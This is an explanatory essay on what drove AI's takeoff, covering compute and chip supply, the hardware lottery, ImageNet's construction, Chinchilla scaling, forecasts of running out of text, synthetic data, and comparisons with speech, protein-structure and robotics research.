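Lengthening training runs cannot add to the growth in compute for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. Training runs for leading models should reach that limit around 2027. After that, compute could keep growing at the same rate only if the number of chips or their speed rose faster than before.

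### When money began to drive growth

Better AI models now attract customers and investors, whose money buys chips to train still better models. But in the early 2010s, training compute could grow quickly without much money, because researchers had barely begun to use the power of cheap gaming hardware.

AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The cards performed roughly a trillion operations a second. At that speed, they could have trained the largest of the five models from 2010 in Epoch AI's table in about 15 hours, and each of the others in less than half an hour. A university laboratory could therefore increase its training compute many times over by buying a few cards and running them for longer.

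The loop did not start the takeoff in training compute, because that takeoff began before companies were paying for large training runs. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the rapid early growth to small clusters of GPUs that researchers could expand quickly. Beyond about 10^22 operations, developers needed large, dedicated clusters, and growth slowed.

Companies took over much of the cost during the 2010s. Within months of AlexNet's success in 2012, Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton and two of his students. Companies began spending large sums on training AI models in late 2015, with AlphaGo. At that stage, the money came mostly from existing businesses such as Google's advertising, so AI development did not depend on revenue from AI products.

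The full loop became important after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following year, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year.

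The loop still depends heavily on expected future sales. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* described planned projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the leading AI companies' profits. According to the paper, which used Anthropic as a case study, financing was still unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centers, would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

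Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, which was still too little to meet demand. Compute was getting cheaper, but customers were increasing their use so quickly that total spending rose.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. During the 1980s and 1990s, most specialized AI computers that reached production suited programs based on logical rules. Chips for neural networks had too few buyers to cover the cost of developing them, and ordinary CPUs were improving so quickly that a specialized chip could soon fall behind. In her account, the delay ended by a "fluke" when researchers found a new use for chips designed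 for games.

There is strong evidence that hardware caused much of the delay. LeCun's check-reading networks did poorly on larger, more complex images. One of his networks from 1998 had 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet, which had a very similar design, had 60 million. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another group did the same task with a small number of GPUs.

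It is harder to show that neural networks won only because GPUs happened to suit them. Their main rivals in image recognition were support vector machines, which classify examples by finding the boundary that best separates the categories. Support vector machines had won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, and they could use GPUs too. In 2008, Bryan Catanzaro and colleagues trained them 9 to 35 times as fast on a GPU as a standard program did on a CPU. Neural networks still overtook them, probably because neural networks could learn their own visual features and kept improving with more data and compute.

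Hooker's best example of a method that unsuitable hardware may have held back is the capsule network, an image-recognition design from 2017 that tries to track how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs, which are much better at plain matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones on suitable chips. Hooker acknowledges that properly testing whether hardware held a method back requires knowing how it would have done on hardware that doesn't exist.

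Since 2012, AI research has also influenced chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can shape hardware as well as adapt to it. Google designed its own chips, called TPUs, for neural networks, and Nvidia added special circuits for matrix multiplication to its GPUs. Today's chips therefore fit today's models closely largely because they were designed to.

That fit could make the lottery matter more in the future. When Hooker wrote, a new chip took two to three years to develop and cost $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers preferred methods that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. A new method now has to compete with one that has had years of chip design behind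 it, a disadvantage neural networks did not face when they first ran on gaming cards.

### Chip supply in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures supply in H100-equivalents. The H100 was Nvidia's most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. Manufacturers do not publish all their sales, so for most of the estimates, the top of the likely range is about twice the bottom.

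By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, and Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the computing capacity. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and could reflect a gap between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them in the quarter that ended in July.

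Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to two million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips, so counting arithmetic operations misses some of the improvement.

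Production relies on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Fast memory, mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, may have been the tightest limit on production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

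Leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. But if the compute for the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year and world capacity grows 2.6-fold, a run that takes 1% of the world's capacity today would need all of it in about seven years. Growth in training compute would have to slow well before then, since companies also need chips to serve their customers.

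## Internet data

Karpathy cut the errors of LeCun's 1989 network by about a third just by training it on seven times as many digits. Larger networks need even more data, because a network with millions of parameters can memorize a small training set. It then gets the training examples right but fails on new ones, a problem called overfitting. When a training set is too big to memorize, the network can lower its error only by learning patterns that many examples share, such as the shape of a dog's ear or the order of words in a question.

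Caltech 101, a popular collection of labeled photographs from the 2000s, had about 9,000 images, far too few to train AlexNet's 60 million parameters. Researchers got more data from material that people had put online for other reasons. People uploaded photographs to show their friends, wrote web pages to sell things or win arguments, and stored programs on GitHub so that others could work on them. Google scanned library books to make them searchable. By 2009, Flickr alone held more than three billion photographs (Deng, Dong and colleagues, *ImageNet*, 2009). Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who had doubted neural networks, wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that the large labeled datasets were possible because people wanted to share their photo collections.

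### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li had assembled Caltech 101 as a doctoral student, checking the images herself over a few months. At Princeton in 2007, she set out to build a dataset covering every kind of object people commonly see. One vision scientist had estimated that there were about 30,000 kinds. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and kept about 22,000 nouns for things a photograph can show.

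Her team then used a program to send WordNet's synonyms for each category to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the program also tried longer phrases ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the team had an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category.

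Most of the candidates were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of raw image searches at around 10%. For mammals it was 26%, according to slides by Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, but it ranged from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 1% for the fanaloka, a small mammal from Madagascar. Somebody therefore had to look at every picture. Li's slides include the calculation:

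40,000 categories × 10,000 pictures × 3 checks ÷ 2 pictures per second = 600 million seconds

That is 19 years (18 in Li's memoir) for one person working around the clock. At full-time hours, the work would have taken about 80 person-years, so 80 people could have finished it in a year. The obstacle was paying and managing that many people on a university budget.

In the summer of 2008, the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could pay strangers small sums for small tasks. Workers read a definition, looked at a set of pictures and clicked on the ones that matched. Some didn't read the definition, so the team added a quiz about it. The team also collected several votes per picture, and more for difficult categories. To learn how reliable a smaller number of votes would be, the team had at least ten people vote on each picture in a sample from every category. A picture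 with two votes in favor and none against was 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. When other people checked 80 categories, 99.7% of the accepted pictures were correct.

ImageNet grew from zero images in July 2008 to three million that December and 11 million by April 2010. By then, the team had hired more than 25,000 workers. The final collection had 14 million images, and according to Understanding AI, the labeling took about two years. The contest that AlexNet won in 2012 used a set of 1.4 million images.

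Most of the tools were new.

| Tool | Started | Use in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 1985 | List of categories |
| Google's image search | 2001 | Finding pictures |
| Flickr | 2004 | A place where people posted photographs |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 2005 | Checking pictures |

WordNet is the exception, and it was also the easiest to replace, because a dictionary could have supplied a rougher list. A team in the early 1990s would have had to take or scan millions of photographs itself before paying anyone to label them.

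Other groups were already using the same new tools. "80 Million Tiny Images" collected its thumbnails by sending WordNet's nouns to search engines, although only 10% to 25% of the images may have been correctly labeled. In the ESP game, pairs of players labeled pictures for free by trying to match each other's labels. If Li had not built a large labeled collection, somebody else probably would have within a few years, but perhaps not such a clean one.

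### How much text there was

Text doesn't need labelers because the token that a language model has to predict is already in it. The main costs are downloading, storing and filtering the text.

Researchers were slow to use the text they had. Many of the language models from 2015 to 2017 in Epoch AI's records were trained on about 930,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a collection based on *Wall Street Journal* articles. Yet in 2013 Google had trained Word2Vec, a simple program that learns which words appear near each other, on 33 billion words, more than OpenAI used for GPT-2 six years later. Training sets for language models then grew 3.7-fold a year.

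| Year | Model | Main sources | Words or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | Unpublished books | 1 billion |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 11 billion |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia | 370 billion |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | Web pages, books, news, code | 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Mostly web pages and code | 16 trillion |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | Web pages, documents, code, model-written text | 36 trillion |

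The figures mix words and tokens, but an English token is about 0.8 words, so this hardly matters next to a 36,000-fold increase.

The supply of text is harder to measure. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the public web had about 2.1 billion pages, or 21 terabytes, in 2000. A web page takes up 10 to 20 times as much space as its plain text, so the text came to one or two terabytes. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 250 to 500 billion tokens.

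In an update under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that search engines index about 510 trillion tokens of web text. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers start from, had about 130 trillion. If the two methods are comparable, the public web grew at least a thousandfold in under 25 years.

Paying people to write that much text would have been too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would need about a year to write as much as Common Crawl contains, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

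### How much text a model needs

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that gives a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

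error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model could remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Training compute is C = 6ND, so for a fixed C, raising N by 1% means cutting D by about 1%. The best balance is the point where those two changes cancel out:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of D to N hardly changes with scale. They put it at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is known as the Chinchilla rule. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses 0.35 for both exponents and a B about 2.85 times A, which gives a ratio of 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20.

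Replacing N with D/20 in the compute formula gives

D = √(20C / 6)

The amount of text needed, D, grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text. For 3 × 10^23 operations, about what GPT-3 used, D is one trillion tokens. For 10^26 operations, it is about 18 trillion.

The researchers tested the rule by training Chinchilla with as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.6% on a broad test of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that 20 tokens per parameter was also close to the best ratio on a different collection of text.

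The rule gives a rough check on whether text was ever too scarce for the available compute. The table shows how much text a language model would have needed with the same compute as some well-known training runs.

| Training run | Compute | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 6 × 10^10 | 450,000 tokens |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.3 billion |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 trillion |
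| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion |

The first two rows are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they are well below the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. But the Brown Corpus, a million words that two linguists compiled in the 1960s, would have been enough in 1989. The web of 2000 had enough text for any training run up to about 2 × 10^22 operations, and possibly 7 × 10^22. In Epoch AI's records, language models did not pass those levels until late 2019 and early 2020. If only a tenth of the text was usable, models would have passed the limit between 2014 and 2016, but the web was much larger by then.

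Language researchers always had enough text for their compute, but they would have run short if fast chips had arrived much earlier. A training run the size of GPT-3's in 2000 would have needed two to four times as much text as the entire public web contained, and in 1990 there was no public web. Labeled photographs were a tighter constraint than text, because the usual collections had only about a hundredth as many images as ImageNet's first release.

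### Why developers depart from the rule

GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Their developers were following OpenAI's 2020 rule of using 1.8 times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. The Chinchilla rule is to use about 3.2 times as much for the same increase.

Many developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues found optimal. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with eight billion parameters, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best model for a given training budget, but a company also pays every time somebody uses the model. A smaller model costs less to run, and over billions of uses the savings can far exceed the extra cost of training. The loss in quality is modest at first. By the formula in *Cerebras-GPT*,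 a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter has about 3% more error than one trained on 20 with the same compute.

Developers call this overtraining, and it uses up text faster. At five times the recommended ratio, a model needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. The table above overstates how much text Grok 4 needed, because a large part of its compute went into training by trial and error, to which the rule does not apply.

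### Forecasts of running out

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would probably use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. They counted books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages as high-quality, and estimated the supply at about nine trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The supply was growing by only 4% to 5% a year. They expected lower-quality text to last until at least 2030.

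In one sense the forecast came true on time. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which was more than the central estimate of the whole supply of high-quality text. But training sets kept growing, because the definition of high-quality text had been too narrow. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and papers, which made the estimated supply five times larger. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the supply by another two to five.

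The 2024 update therefore estimated the usable supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would reach the limit between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028 with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 operations. Fivefold overtraining would make the most likely date a year earlier.

We can't judge that forecast yet, but 2028 now looks too early. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, among the most any developer has reported, are about an eighth of the estimated supply. *Motif 3* (2026) used 12.5 trillion. Several leading companies keep their figures secret, so some training sets could be much larger. Compute is also behind schedule. The largest training run Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026 used a hundredth of the compute of the one in the forecast. At fivefold growth a year, that gap would close around mid-2029.

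Some people in the industry think developers have already reached the limit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data", and Elon Musk claimed in 2025 that AI developers had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes data as having replaced compute as the main bottleneck. These views are easier to reconcile with the forecast if developers have used most of the best text but a lot of mediocre text remains.

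Private text would not help for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but that adding all of it would delay the limit by only a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Using it would violate people's privacy, and competing companies own different parts of it. Developers could instead keep the text fixed and make the models larger. In the Chinchilla formula, this could improve them as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in compute would, after which the B / D^β term stops further progress.

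### Text that models write

Developers can also get more out of the text they have. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes several methods, including stronger safeguards against memorizing, combining the predictions of several models, and text diffusion. The most common method is to have a model rewrite existing documents, for example by turning a web page into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers.

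*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much rewriting training data helps. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter. Rewriting it first takes another four per parameter of the rewriting model, two to read the original and two to write the new version. If both models are the same size, a rewritten token takes ten operations per parameter instead of six.

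Rewrites were still worth using. Even with plenty of human text available, the best share of rewrites in the training mixture rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 training operations to 32% at 10^22. The largest model trained on this mixture used about a tenth of the training compute of the model that wrote the rewrites. It predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, although its average over all 16 was slightly worse. Part of the gain came from the rewriter's own training data, which included better mathematics and code than the new model's human text.

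A second experiment removed that advantage. The researchers used only five billion tokens of human text, trained a rewriter on it, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. Without rewrites, the three-billion-parameter model got worse after about three passes through the text. Adding rewrites improved results at every model size tested. The rewriter had no information beyond the original text, so the gain probably came from variety, much as slightly shifted digits helped Karpathy's network. The leading models use thousands of times more training compute than these, so the benefit could change at larger scales.

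Models that learn only from other models' output can deteriorate. In experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the text became more uniform and less realistic with each generation. Mixing in human text or basing each generated document on a human original reduces the problem. Generated text is plentiful, since OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024.

### Learning by trial and error

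Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, needs problems instead of documents. A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The program can compare a mathematics answer with a known one, run tests on code, or use the rules of a game to determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games.

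Developers began using this method on a large scale for language models in 2024. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71% by trial and error, without showing it any worked solutions in that stage of training. But the model had already learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text. Trial and error works only if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, only about one in 625 sets of 16 attempts will include a success.

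Human text still gives language models their starting ability, but further progress in mathematics and programming depends more on compute and on a supply of problems whose solutions can be checked reliably. Essays and business plans are harder for a program to grade, so for work like that developers still rely on people's judgments, or on models trained on those judgments.

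## Which condition AI was waiting for

A field that has every input it needs except one should take off soon after that input arrives. The date of a takeoff is therefore evidence about which input was missing, called the binding condition. The best candidate for AI's takeoff in the early 2010s is cheap parallel computing, but the date alone is weak evidence for this because large datasets and several useful ideas arrived at about the same time. Fields that received these inputs in a different order provide better evidence, and in some of them the missing input was something other than computing.

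### Dating the takeoff

Different measures put the start of AI's takeoff as much as ten years apart.

| Measure | Date of change | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2010 | Doubling time fell from 21 months to 6 |
| Speech recognition | 2009–2012 | Leading laboratories switched to deep networks |
| Image recognition | 2012 | Winning error in the ImageNet contest fell from 25.8% to 16.4% |
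| Very large training runs | Late 2015 | Companies began training models far above the earlier trend |
| Language-model compute | 2017–2020 | Language models caught up with the largest models of other kinds |

Most histories date AI's takeoff to 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Sevilla and colleagues argue for 2010. By then, researchers were already training large networks on GPUs, some as deep as AlexNet or with more parameters. Neural networks had also set records at reading handwritten digits and predicting words in newspaper text. Speech researchers, too, changed their minds about deep networks before AlexNet. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009, and by early 2012 four leading laboratories expected deep networks to bring major advances.

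Language models took off later. Epoch AI found that the compute used for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, roughly twice as fast as for notable AI models overall. Growth for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Records from before 2017 are too sparse to show exactly when the fast growth began.

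The answer depends on which measure we use to date the takeoff. A takeoff in 2010 or 2012 would have come soon after programmable GPUs, while one in 2017 would have come soon after the transformer and the first very large corporate training runs.

### AlexNet and the network of 1998

In the ImageNet contest, a program had to identify which of 1,000 categories a photograph showed. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct category was not among the program's five best guesses. The table combines results from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) with later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

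| Year | Winning entry | Neural network? | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | No | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | No | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Yes | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Yes | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Yes | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Yes | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Yes | 2.25% |

The 2012 runner-up, which didn't use a neural network, had an error of 26.2%. That was slightly worse than the previous year's winner, although the organizers had changed some of the categories. A version of AlexNet trained on extra images had an error of 15.3%, lower than the official winner's.

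AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how the error rate is transformed. The years after 2012 are better evidence of a takeoff. The winning error rate fell by 9% in 2011, by 36% in 2012 and then by an average of 33% a year until 2017. AlexNet's gain was about the same as the yearly gains that followed, so 2012 looks like the first year of a faster trend. But the earlier trend consists of a single year's change, and nobody can say how the older methods would have done with five more years of work, because researchers soon moved away from them. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and most of them used convolutional networks.

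Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. Its design closely resembled that of LeNet-5, a digit-reading network that LeCun's group described in 1998.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Numbers per image | 1,024 | About 150,000 |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
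| Training time | 2–3 days | 5–6 days |

Convolution, backpropagation and training on shifted copies of images were all old. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with new remarks, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton considered the most important new feature of their design to be a simple rule in each layer that replaces negative totals with zero. In a small test, a network with this rule reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the older rule. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have taken about five years to give the same speed-up. The team also used dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced only in the summer of 2012, and without it the network overfitted badly.

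The other new features mattered less. Balancing neighboring numbers within a layer cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, changing how the network summarized neighboring patches cut it by 0.3, and averaging five networks instead of using one cut it by 1.8. If these gains simply add up, AlexNet would have had an error of about 20% without them and still won easily.

LeCun's group trained LeNet-5 on a processor that could do at most 400 million operations a second. At that speed, AlexNet would have taken about 37 years to train.

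In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tested the effect of data directly. They trained a network much like AlexNet on Caltech 101 alone, using 30 photographs per category, and it labeled 46.5% of the test photographs correctly. The best hand-designed system managed about 84%. When they trained the network on ImageNet first and then adapted it to Caltech 101, it got 86.5% right. With the datasets of the mid-2000s, a network like AlexNet would have done much worse than hand-designed systems, even on 2012 chips.

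Chips and data weren't enough without a neural network, either. In 2011, a University of Amsterdam team trained a support vector machine on a GPU and won the contest's other task, naming an object and marking its location, with an error of 42.5%. AlexNet's team got 34.2% a year later, even though Russakovsky and colleagues consider its method for locating objects weaker than the Amsterdam team's.

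AlexNet needed three inputs: programmable GPUs (2006 and 2007), ImageNet (2009), and dropout (2012). Their order of arrival doesn't settle which one was holding AI back. Dropout came last, but it is unlikely to have been the constraint, since more data or a smaller network would also have reduced overfitting.

### How strongly the date favors chips

A simple calculation, using probabilities invented for illustration, shows how much we can learn from a date. Suppose AI's takeoff could have come in any of the 40 years from 1982 to 2021, and compare two explanations.

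If only ideas mattered, and the crucial idea was equally likely to come in any year, the chance of a takeoff in the five years after programmable GPUs spread (2008 to 2012) is 5/40, or 12.5%. If chips were the binding condition, a takeoff in those years was much more likely, perhaps 60%. The ratio is

0.60 / 0.125 = 4.8

so the date is about five times as likely under the chip explanation. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give chips a probability of 83%. Someone who had started at 20% should move to 55%.

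Reasonable changes to the assumptions make a large difference.

| Assumption | Chance if only ideas mattered | Chance if chips were binding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.5% | 60% | 4.8 |
| The yearly chance of the crucial idea doubles every decade | 16% | 60% | 3.8 |
| A takeoff after any of four hardware advances would have counted | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Language progress dates the takeoff, so it falls outside the window | 87.5% | 40% | 0.46 |

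The second row allows for growth in the number of researchers, which makes a late idea more likely than an early one. The third accounts for hindsight, since we chose the five years after programmable GPUs knowing that AI took off then. If it had taken off in the early 1990s, people might have credited fast workstations, and if it had taken off around 2000, they might have credited clusters of cheap computers. Four separate five-year windows would cover half of the 40 years, so a random date would have a 50% chance of seeming to confirm that chips mattered.

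In the last row, the evidence favors ideas by about two to one. Language models may well have needed better chips than image networks did, which would give the chip explanation a later window, but that window would also be chosen after the fact.

The calculation also leaves out training data. ImageNet appeared in the same five years, so someone who thinks AI was waiting for labeled photographs could also assign a 60% probability to the takeoff happening in those years. The likelihood ratio between the chip and data explanations would be 1, so the date would give no reason to prefer either. The same problem arises whenever two inputs grow together.

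Ratios from independent cases multiply, so three cases with a ratio of five each would give 125 to one. AI's takeoff is only one case, and AI's subfields aren't fully independent because they share chips, researchers and methods. But they are still worth comparing, because they got their data at very different times.

### Speech, protein structure and robotics

Cheap programmable GPUs became available to all four fields in the table at the same time, from about 2007.

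| Field | Large public datasets | Main neural-network methods | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Early 1990s | Late 1980s | 2009–2012 |
| Image recognition | 2009 | 1989 | 2012 |
| Protein structure | Grew steadily from 1971 | 2015–2017 | 2018–2020 |
| Robot handling of objects | Small until the mid-2020s | 2010s | Not clear by the end of 2025 |

Speech recognition is the best evidence that AI was waiting for chips. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that most systems of the time had two main parts. One handled the timing of speech, and the other measured how well each brief stretch of sound matched each possible speech sound. Researchers could replace the second part with a deep network and leave the rest unchanged.

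In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft trained a deep network to recognize speech using about 300 hours of Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations recorded in the early 1990s. On one test, the network got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the older method trained on the same recordings. The older method needed about 2,000 hours of recordings to do as well. The Switchboard recordings had been available for nearly 20 years, so a lack of data cannot explain the delay.

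Faster chips remain the most likely reason that deep networks succeeded when researchers returned to them, though a new training method helped persuade people to try again. In 2006, Hinton and his colleagues proposed training a deep network one layer at a time on unlabeled data before the usual training with labels. Many researchers regarded this as the breakthrough that made deep networks possible, and the early speech systems used it. But researchers later found that it added little when they had plenty of labeled data, and AlexNet's designers left it out.

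Speech recognition kept improving. In 2016, Microsoft's system got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. OpenAI trained its Whisper system, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. So the growth of internet data helped speech recognition after its takeoff, even though the takeoff had not required it.

Public data on protein structure had existed for even longer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Since 1971, biologists have deposited the shapes they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 50,000 structures in 2008 and about 170,000 in 2020. In a contest called CASP, held since 1994, researchers predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. From 2006 to 2016, the top entrant's typical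 score on the hardest category of proteins stayed at around 40 out of 100 or lower. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

Neither computing power nor the number of known protein structures was the main obstacle. GPUs had been available for more than a decade when AlphaFold 2 was developed, and training it took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's chips, a modest amount of computing for a large company. In a 2024 study, Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2 on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, and it came close to full accuracy. The Protein Data Bank had reached 10,000 structures by around 1999.

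A lack of ideas is the best explanation for this delay. Around 2010, biologists found better ways to identify pairs of positions in a protein that tend to mutate together, which suggests they touch in the folded shape. In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago applied a network with residual connections, an idea from image recognition, to the same problem. AlphaFold 2 then used attention, which came from machine translation. The takeoff in images and language therefore gave protein researchers methods they had lacked.

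Data still played some part. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related ones from many species, and the collections of known sequences grew enormously as DNA sequencing became cheap. The small-data experiment used those modern collections, so it doesn't show that AlphaFold 2 would have worked in 1999.

Robotics had the chips and could borrow the methods, but it had nothing like the web to learn from. People don't upload records of the forces and joint angles involved in loading a dishwasher. Researchers usually have to collect such data by steering robots by hand, one attempt at a time. In 2023, dozens of laboratories pooled their recordings from 22 types of robot, which came to about a million attempts. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people and machines handling objects. Reading Qwen3's 36 trillion training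 tokens at 240 words a minute would take about two billion hours, over 7,000 times as long. This comparison is crude, because an hour of handling objects contains far more information than an hour of text, but the gap is very large.

Robotics progressed sooner in areas where data was easier to get. Simulations can generate training data for walking robots, and by 2019 researchers were transferring skills learned this way to real four-legged machines. Cars can record data whenever somebody drives them, and in 2025 Waymo's driverless cars were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. Robots that handle household objects were further behind. At the end of 2025, they could fold laundry in demonstrations, but no company was selling one that did housework reliably without human help.

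Scarce data is probably not the only reason robotics has been slow to improve. Robot hands are expensive and fragile, good touch sensors are rare, and dropping a glass does more damage than mislabeling a photograph. If robots improve quickly as their datasets grow, that will be better evidence for the data explanation than any from the years of delay.

### Weighing the four answers

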